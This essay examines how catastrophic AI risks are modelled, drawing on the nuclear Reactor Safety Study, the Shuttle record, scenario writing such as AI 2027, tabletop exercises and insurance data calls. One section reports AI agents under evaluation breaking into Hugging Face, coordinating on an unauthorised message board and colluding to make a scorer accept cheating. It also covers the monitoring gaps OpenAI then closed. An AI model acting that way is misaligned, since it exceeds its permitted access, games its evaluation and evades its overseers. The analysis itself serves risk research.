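Thompson and Smith distinguish between "weather-like" and "climate-like" tasks. A weather model makes a new forecast every six hours, so its users soon learn how good it is. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the system may change so much that the next forecast needs a different model. In the later slides *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson (2025) adds that confidence in a model can come from data while the model stays within past experience, but beyond that it has to come from expert judgement of the assumptions.

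Most AI catastrophes are climate-like. As Jackson and colleagues explain, this creates a dilemma because nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to prevent those outcomes. They propose testing parts of the model instead. For example, researchers can run a trial to measure how much novice hackers gain from an AI model, and compare the result with the risk model's assumption. Even past cyberattacks are hard to use as a test, because sources differ widely on how much damage the attacks did. Where outcomes do exist, a run of errors in the same direction is the warning sign, as with the forecasts of AI progress that kept turning out too low.

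Nuclear power and the Space Shuttle have longer records, and in both cases early estimates of the risk did badly.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, which started the study, was responsible for promoting nuclear power. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the episode, some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final study in October 1975. Its press release put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion. After complaints from critics and Congressman Morris Udall, the commission set up a review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

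The reviewers praised the method and called fault and event trees the best tool available, given adequate data. But they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought it greatly understated its margins of error. They blamed poor data, questionable statistics and the inability to quantify common-cause failures. They also found that the study's staff had evaded some valid criticism, and that the executive summary described the report poorly and made reactors look safer than the analysis justified.

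In January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting these findings. The commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. An internal survey circulated by the commission's lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), found that only three uses of the study needed reconsideration, but that most official letters on the subject had failed to explain the uncertainties properly.

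The decision briefly discouraged the commission's staff from using risk assessment. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had partly anticipated it, and the inquiries that followed called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the commission's new chairman considered risk assessment important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. The field had kept the method but largely stopped trying to prove with a single number that reactors were safe.

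The study predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, counts three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, roughly four times the predicted rate. Three is a small number, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of seeing at least that many would have been only about 4%. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the study covered only American reactors and one of the accidents was at Chernobyl. More importantly, Benjamin and colleagues attribute only the Fukushima accident to a known risk. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because of inadequate control-room instruments, and Chernobyl began with operator errors of a kind that risk analyses did not cover.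 Without those two accidents, the rate is close to the prediction.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

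The managers relied heavily on past success. Yet at a risk of 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, so those safe returns barely distinguished between the two figures. The Shuttle's full record of 135 flights and two losses does distinguish between them, because the chance of at least two losses is about 39% at 1 in 100 and about one in a million at 1 in 100,000.

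The damage found after earlier flights was more informative than the number of successes. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth that would have caused failure, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

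NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, fitted to test data without an understanding of the physics. Some data points were twice the value on the fitted curve and others were half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Feynman saw little wrong with making such a model, but he thought it was a mistake to believe its answer.

Benjamin and colleagues collected other estimates of the chance of losing the crew on one flight.

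| Date of estimate | Chance per flight | How analysts obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | about 1 in 35 | More use of data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but without integrating the Shuttle's parts |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003 |
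| In hindsight, for the first flight | 1 in 12 | Full model, with the lessons of both accidents |

A better figure was already available in 1983, before the first accident. The 1998 estimate shows that a later and more elaborate analysis can be worse.

NASA came to rely more on risk assessment after *Challenger*. In 1996 its head, Daniel Goldin, ordered a risk model for choosing upgrades. By NASA's account, he complained that the agency had spent billions on upgrades without knowing how much they improved safety. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimates that the shuttle's risk eventually fell by almost a factor of ten. However, it barely fell over the first 25 flights, and the large improvements came after accidents had exposed the main causes. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk estimates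 for new rockets tend to be too low because the models usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already removed. They instead estimate the risk of first flights from the historical record. An assessment of a new AI model that relies on experience with its predecessors may underestimate risk for the same reason.

### Looking for missing pathways

A model that leaves out a path to harm in effect gives that path a probability of zero. Analysts can look for such gaps by listing everything they have excluded and asking whether any of it could matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, criticized nuclear risk studies that considered damage to the reactor core but ignored the used fuel in storage pools.

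The clearest recent example in AI is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for six days at OpenAI's offices and found that the agents had coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents took part in this communication, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), and they also worked together to make the scoring system accept cheating.

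Earlier risk assessments had covered parts of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported OpenAI's warning that coming models might be able to help with complex intrusions. Scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. OpenAI's framework also listed loss of control as a danger. But OpenAI's warning was about models that assist attackers, and all nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios begin with human attackers. None of these assessments seems to have described an attack on another company that began inside a developer's own test.

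OpenAI's precautions had a similar gap. Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Watching only the most capable system would not have been enough either, because OpenAI says Astra, the model that alarmed the company in August, was not involved. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot.

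OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain level of ability use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet. These changes address a common cause as well as a missing path, but analysts cannot tell from them how many other paths are missing.

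### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues offer a way to include errors that nobody has found. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the probability if its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed)

where *X* is the catastrophe and P(X|flawed) means the probability of *X* if the argument is flawed. Suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

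A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest estimating the chance of a flaw in a particular report by considering the background theory, the model and the calculation separately. Even calculations fail surprisingly often. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

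One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can hardly be any lower. For a reported risk of 10%, the correction makes little difference. The formula therefore matters most when someone claims that a disaster is almost impossible.

Another objection is that the extra risk can never disappear, because no argument is certain. But a second, independent argument that reaches the same conclusion can reduce it. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. This calculation again assumes that the arguments are independent. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that they share a flaw, the total is about 100 in a billion.

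The formula's weakness is that P(X|flawed) is mostly a guess. If it were 1 in 10, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000. So the formula cannot provide a precise risk, but it shows when further work on the original calculation is pointless. For a young field such as AI risk modelling, one might put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 10 and the risk in that case at 1 in 100. The total risk would then be at least 1 in 1,000, however low the calculated risk was.

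Benjamin and colleagues take a more empirical approach and compare the total risk of past systems with the part that analysts knew about. The ratio was about 5 for the Shuttle just before *Challenger*, about 10 for the early Soyuz rockets, which Soviet engineers built under extreme time pressure, and about 1 for the American Delta, which used proven technology. They propose a safety margin based on such ratios. With a margin of 5, a system that must not fail more than once in 1,000 uses would need a calculated risk below 1 in 5,000.

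Complexity, new technology and pressure to meet deadlines all tend to raise the ratio, and frontier AI has all three. But nobody has the data to calculate a margin for AI, and multiplying an extremely low estimate by a margin doesn't correct it enough. Ten times one in a billion is only one in 100 million, a hundredth of what the formula gave.

### Model-land and the case for writing models down

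Thompson and Smith's "model-land" is a hypothetical world in which researchers judge simulations against other simulations and treat the frequency of a result in their runs as its probability in reality. Everything there is well defined and the statistics work, but a "Big Surprise", an event that the model cannot produce, is impossible. Someone who used 10,000 simulated ransomware attacks to judge the danger of AI in June 2026 could have checked every calculation and still had no hint of the events of July.

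They also warn that adding detail can make a model less accurate, and that even the best available model may be useless for a decision. They assess a model by its agreement with the past, its success on new predictions where possible, and expert judgement, not by whether its output looks realistic. They accept that some models meet this standard, and in Pakistan they helped aid organisations use heatwave forecasts, which are reliable enough several days ahead to release money before the heat arrives. Where a forecast contains no useful information, they advise leaving it out and deciding on other grounds.

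Defenders of risk models mainly reply that people who reject an explicit model still rely on assumptions, and nobody can correct assumptions that are left unstated. Touzet and colleagues argue that modelling organises what people know about a risk, and that analysts should keep updating a model with test results and incidents. The Shuttle case supports them. Feynman could show exactly why the erosion model deserved little trust, because NASA had written down its formula and data. He had no comparable working to examine for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The written account also has to be clear, and Lewis's reviewers complained that they had great difficulty following the reasoning in the reactor study.

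This is a good reason to build models, but a weaker reason to believe their current results. Thompson and Smith argue that a Big Surprise invalidates a model's probabilities rather than just updating them. They seem right about the cyber models, because a formula that starts with the number of human attackers needs more than a new value to account for AI agents that attack during a test.

Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a list of every assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it and the level of confidence. Analysts would review the list whenever developers release a much more capable AI model, someone documents a new kind of attack, or an assumption proves false, rather than simply waiting for an annual update. Thompson and Smith add a "purple light" to their own forecasting systems to warn users not to interpret the output as usual when the model has entered conditions it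 has never explored.

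## Writing scenarios and rehearsing them

In spring 2025, more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the think tank RAND began asking officials and analysts what a US president should do about cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of these exercises. Unlike SaferAI's risk models, the exercises didn't need a human attacker, because participants didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was. The exercises only loosely resembled the real incident, since RAND's imaginary agents took over factories and the real ones were trying to cheat on a test. But the participants had at least thought about a kind of event that the risk models omitted.

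Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the set of possible large-scale harms the "catastrophic event space". They consider the inability to fill it with scenarios the central limitation of current risk analysis. In Kaplan and Garrick's list, an analyst has to write down a scenario before estimating its likelihood and damage. People tend to list disasters like those they have already seen, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. Knowing the broad trends is not enough for planning. According to RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind past upheavals but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these could take, and had to rework their strategies as events unfolded.

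Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s because nobody could learn about nuclear war from experience. He took the word from film-making. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland adapted the method for business at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Wack's team described futures in which the producing countries held back oil and the price jumped, while most of the industry expected cheap and growing supplies. The producers did cut supply and the price did jump in October 1973, and by most accounts Shell adjusted faster than its rivals. Those accounts come largely from people who took part, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Wack thought their purpose was to change how managers saw the world, more than to predict events.

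### Building a set of scenarios

Planners start from a specific decision, because nobody can act on a general description of the future. Suppose a company has an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and must decide whether to release it to everyone now or restrict it to vetted partners for the first six months. The planners list the factors that could affect the outcome, such as how fast hospitals and banks repair flaws, what rivals publish, new laws and the public mood.

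The planners then separate what is practically settled from what is uncertain. Anyone can already download some capable models, and nobody can recall them, so every future includes that fact. Two open questions matter a great deal in this example: whether defenders will repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, and whether a rival will publish the weights of an equally capable model within six months. The possible answers combine to give four futures. The planners write a page or two about each and test both options in all four.

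| Future | Release to everyone | Vetted partners for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Fast repairs, no rival model | Wide benefits, little harm | Most customers wait for little reason |
| Fast repairs, rival model | Little harm, and the company keeps its customers | Customers move to the rival |
| Slow repairs, no rival model | The company's model causes most of the new attacks | Defenders get a six-month start |
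| Slow repairs, rival model | Attackers have two models to choose from | Defenders get a shorter start, then attacks rise anyway |

The table shows that the case for restricting access depends almost entirely on repairs being slow, though it doesn't settle which option to choose. In the last row, the case also depends on how defenders use the time.

Finally, the planners choose early signs that would show which scenario is unfolding. The number of days hospitals take to install an urgent fix would be a good sign. A successful attack on a hospital would also be informative, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

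The method's weak point is the choice of questions. Five yes-or-no questions would produce 32 futures, too many to expect people to read. Planners therefore leave out most of what is uncertain, and a surprise can come from anything they left out.

### Contrasting futures for 2030

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In the first, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open models. In the second, companies automate so many tasks that they disrupt the workforce. The third is a "Wild West" of moderately capable tools, many of them made for crime. In the fourth, an AI system is so general that nobody can test it for every use, and in the fifth, AI disappoints. The OECD, a group of mostly rich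 countries, later published four simpler scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treated all of them as plausible.

A set of scenarios like this is hard to prove wrong because one of them will usually resemble what happens, but events can rule out individual scenarios. In the British scenario where AI disappoints, the best AI of 2030 is only slightly ahead of the systems of 2023. AI passed that point long ago, as the FrontierMath scores show, so a ministry that adopted all five scenarios should have dropped that one by now. The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress, which makes them useful for planning for jobs or electricity demand, but someone worried about who will control AI would learn more from the British set.

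### AI 2027 and how it has compared with events

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a single course of events over about 50 pages, mostly month by month. The project's director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with several co-authors. As summarised in the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, AI agents start out expensive and unreliable, become useful for AI research, and then match the best human experts at it. By late 2027, one data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI researchers, each many times faster than the best human engineer. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the leading US company races on and humanity loses control, and another in which the company slows down and keeps control.

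Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that, at each point, the team had written down what it thought was most likely to happen next. Some of the dates came from quantitative models. The year in the title was never a firm deadline, and Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028.

Because the story has dates and figures, people can score it. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the story would take about 18 months. The paper also adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, and its rapid climb to superintelligence then runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

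An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 53 predictions after one year. It counted 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups count as successes, which gives a headline rate of 27 out of 53, or 51%. The rate rises to 61% without the untestable predictions, and to 87% without the emerging ones as well. The ten on-track predictions count as successes even though they have not come true yet. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how the scorer sorts the predictions, and the safest conclusion is that few had clearly failed.

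The tracker's author also noticed that risks were arriving before the abilities expected to produce them. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit this pattern, since it did not require AI that could automate all AI research. A planner who had waited for the scenario's abilities to appear before preparing for its dangers would have started too late.

Some early doubters have come closer to the project's view. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* in 2025 and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later they found many of the specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. The project had meanwhile pushed its own dates back during 2025, then moved them earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. The scenario looked too fast in February but too slow within the year by METR's later measure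 of the speed-up in AI research, so an assessment from any one month deserves little weight.

### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

Suppose that a story has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. No single step looks doubtful, but the probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Even if every step were 95% likely, the whole story would have only a 60% chance.

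If each of a scenario's ten steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has an 11% chance of happening, but it may still be the best single guess. Suppose each step has one alternative, and a change to one step doesn't affect the odds of later ones. Each version with one changed step then has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7%. There are ten such versions, so the chance of getting at least nine of the ten steps right is 38%. Some wrong steps matter more than others. If *AI 2027* is wrong about which month a company releases a product, little else changes, but if nobody manages to automate AI research, most of the later story won't happen.

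People tend to judge a detailed scenario as more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Yet the second group's average estimate was about three times as high.

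The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and a reason makes an outcome easier to believe. Good scenario writers supply reasons throughout, which makes their work useful for planning, but readers should therefore be suspicious of how likely it feels.

### Using a scenario to recommend a course

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* in the same detailed form, but calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo calls the technique "scenario scrutiny". He argues that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone spells out each step needed to carry them out.

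The technique has already exposed a possible flaw in this plan. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the United States and China make a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks serious regulation within the United States would more realistically come first, and would make the deal easier. A one-line recommendation to "negotiate a slowdown" would not have raised the question of order.

Another reader objected that controls on large data centres would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the sharing of research. A defender replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow progress in algorithms. Someone else asked what would keep the critic's alternative stable once both governments knew such an algorithm and could each run it in secret. Questions like this are worth asking, and they are hard to ask about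 a plan without details.

The story can show whether the parts of a plan fit together, but it gives little idea of whether anyone will adopt the plan, because the authors assume that governments follow their advice. Kokotajlo was encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies later signed a petition asking for governments to have the ability to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

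### Reconstructing a disaster that has not happened

In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has already gone wrong and work out how. This can make doubts easier to raise, since nobody has to argue that failure is likely. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies the idea to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper and co-authors ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. They end with two scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

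In the interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major event as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some frontier AI laws use similar thresholds. He hopes the study will help prevent such an attack or, failing that, make the debate afterwards better informed so that there isn't a second.

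According to one prediction, the attackers will probably use either a model whose weights anyone can download or a closed model with poor safeguards. This excludes only closed models with good safeguards, and almost any safeguards would look poor after a successful attack. The prediction can therefore be properly tested only if someone defines "poor" in advance. It is more useful as a guide to prevention, because it draws attention to the decisions to publish weights and to release a model before its safeguards are ready.

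### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Planners in the Shell tradition usually leave probabilities out of their scenarios. A manager who sees "60%" beside one future will tend to plan for that one and forget the rest, which defeats the purpose of writing several. A probability for a whole story also means little, because each added detail lowers it. RAND's imaginary cyberattack, which kills exactly 26 people in Los Angeles, had almost no chance of happening precisely as written, but that isn't a flaw in the exercise.

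Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, see a danger in policymakers using fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI. They write that a common tactic is to move away from probabilistic thinking, which is prone to errors of its own. But without probabilities, a vivid, far-fetched story can attract as much money as a dull, likely one. Readers will also supply their own probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests these will be too high for the best-written stories.

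One way out is to put probabilities on the questions that separate the futures rather than on the stories. For the company with a flaw-finding model, forecasters could estimate the chance that a rival publishes comparable weights within six months, and then check whether it did. If they put this at 30% and slow repairs at 40%, and the two were independent, the last row of the table would have a 12% chance. They are probably not independent, because a freely available model would find more flaws for defenders to repair. Forecasters who work out the number at least have to discuss that link. The approach helps much less where forecasters differ by a factor of more than 100, as they do on existential catastrophe.

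### Playing a scenario out

In a tabletop exercise, people take on roles, receive news of a crisis and have to choose a response, which is harder than reading about the crisis. RAND's version lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players acted as the president's most senior security advisers and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

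In the first turn, players hear of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players reconsider their first decisions and make new ones, while notetakers record what the players argued about and what they wished they had.

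The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Attribution was bound to matter because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity, but it is a real finding that the two responses were ones a president could hardly combine. Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

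They found that they lacked some basic means of responding. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and doubted that the government could shut down robots and vehicles on a large scale. It would need help from the companies that make and run them, including some companies abroad. They also thought the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game developed by researchers in the UK and elsewhere, covers years of AI development instead of a week. Teams play governments and AI companies, choose which technologies to pursue, and negotiate. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. Races between teams were destabilising, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams often reached agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and cybersecurity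 was critical to staying ahead. These lessons are the facilitators' impressions, and teams may race partly because the rules reward it.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while it prepared *AI 2027*. One player played the AI systems, so the others had to decide whether to trust advice from someone who might have hidden aims. The project had no trend to extrapolate for how presidents, companies and rival states might react, so it got ideas from watching the players.

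Exercises are especially good at revealing gaps in authority and slow communication, because players run into them. In 2019 the US health department rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states had trouble requesting supplies. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, before anyone had fixed these problems. Finding problems in an exercise is useful only if someone has the responsibility and the money to fix them.

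No exercise can show how likely a crisis is, because its designers chose to include the crisis. Exercises are also weak evidence of what real leaders would do. If all four RAND groups had made the same choice, and they were a random sample of possible groups, the true share of groups that would make it could still be as low as 47% (at 95% confidence). If groups made the same choice in all of 43 games, this lower limit would rise to 93%, but only for groups like those that played. In RAND's four runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

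### Exercises inside AI companies

The US government and AI companies held their first joint exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

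The planning that Curi describes is more about the public and political revolt after the attack than about stopping it, and focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws that politicians will seek after a disaster. This is ordinary corporate planning, and some of it may lead to better laws. But it would not fill the gaps that RAND's players found, and a company could finish such an exercise still not knowing who can order a data centre offline.

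Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to 12 months. Their view deserves attention because they may know about models that outsiders have never seen, but it may also come partly from the rehearsals. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine one of the candidates winning, and afterwards they rated that result as more likely. Executives who have spent an afternoon dealing with an imaginary blackout could easily make the same mistake.

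Separate rehearsals can also miss conflicts between organisations' plans. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and give little attention to how different organisations would respond together. If AI agents escaped, a cloud provider might plan to shut down its servers when a government agency ordered it, while the agency planned to give the order when the provider confirmed the problem. Each plan seems reasonable on its own, but together they would leave each organisation waiting for the other while the servers kept running.

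Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a set of standard scenarios, including what would trigger each action and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in the plans. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Companies have reasons to resist, since a filed plan reduces managers' freedom and most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha therefore suggests both rewards for good plans, such as eligibility for government contracts, and bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own triggers were met.

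### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

War games about AI seldom end with an estimate of the total damage. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government get one from insurers, as it already does for terrorism. Under a programme Congress created in 2002, the government shares extreme losses from terrorism with private insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has also made a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what it would cost.

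In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia at about the same time as a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how quickly the cloud service recovers. Insurers then calculate their losses and how much the government would pay under the programme. At present, an insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $500 million in such premiums and $1 billion in losses would pay the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $900 million, or $280 million in all, and the government would pay the other $720 million.

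All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. They argue that much of this experience would apply to AI, since insurers already estimate the damage from cyberattacks and biological weapons that don't involve AI. The exercise could be worthwhile even if the estimates were poor, because writing the scenarios makes people think of countermeasures, some of which they can introduce immediately.

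AI disasters could be harder to price than terrorist attacks because they might be global and one could set off others. Carpenter and colleagues accept this, but reply that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. A reader objected that insurers have already refused to cover AI risks because nobody can quantify them. This is a stronger objection to selling policies than to pricing scenarios, because an insurer needs a disaster's probability to set a premium, but not to estimate the damage from a described event.

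For the same reason, Carpenter and colleagues seem wrong to argue for the proposal on the grounds that the discipline of underwriting will calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion. If such an attack had a yearly chance of one in 1,000, the expected loss would be about $240 million a year. If the chance were one in a million, it would be about $240,000. The insurers' estimate of the damage would be the same in both cases. A data call for AI would provide the scenarios and damage estimates for Kaplan and Garrick's list, but somebody would still have to supply the likelihoods or find a way to decide without them.

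## Choosing an action when the probabilities are disputed

A decision rule ranks a list of possible actions, given the ways events could turn out and a value for each result. Only some rules need probabilities. Different rules can rank different actions first from the same list, so people who cannot agree on the probabilities may also have to argue about which rule to use.

The company in the earlier example has an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It can release the model to everyone now, stage the release by starting with vetted partners, or hold the model back for its own use. In the benign case, attackers gain little from the model. In the troublesome case, they cause a wave of damaging break-ins before defenders catch up. In the severe case, hospitals and power grids fail for weeks. The payoffs are invented point scores that combine the benefit and harm to the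 public. Holding back still loses 20 points in the severe case, because somebody may steal the model.

| Action | Benign | Troublesome | Severe | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 20 | −500 | 81.6 | −500 | 480 |
| Staged release | 70 | 40 | −100 | 64.2 | −100 | 80 |
| Hold | 10 | 10 | −20 | 9.4 | −20 | 90 |

Each of the last three columns scores the actions under a different rule. A company that maximises expected value releases now, one that wants the best worst-case result holds, and one that wants the smallest regret stages the release.

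### Weighing results by their probability

The expected-value rule weights each payoff by its probability. If the three cases have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, an immediate release scores

0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × (−500) = 81.6

The usual argument for this rule is that gains and losses average out. Someone who makes many separate decisions of similar size will very probably do better in total by following it than by following any other.

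The result depends heavily on the 2%. Suppose that the troublesome case stays at 8% and the severe case has probability *p*, with the benign case taking up the rest. The expected values are then

release now: 93.6 − 600p
staged release: 67.6 − 170p
hold: 10 − 30p

Staged release becomes better than immediate release once *p* passes 26/430, or about 6%, and holding becomes best above 41%. Experts' views on the likelihood of AI catastrophe span a much wider range. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) denies that today's leading companies can build superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as putting the existential risk at 10% on one occasion and above 50% on another. These views concern the fate of humanity, not the damage from one release,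 but if experts differ even a tenth as much about the severe case, the company cannot use expected value to decide what to do.

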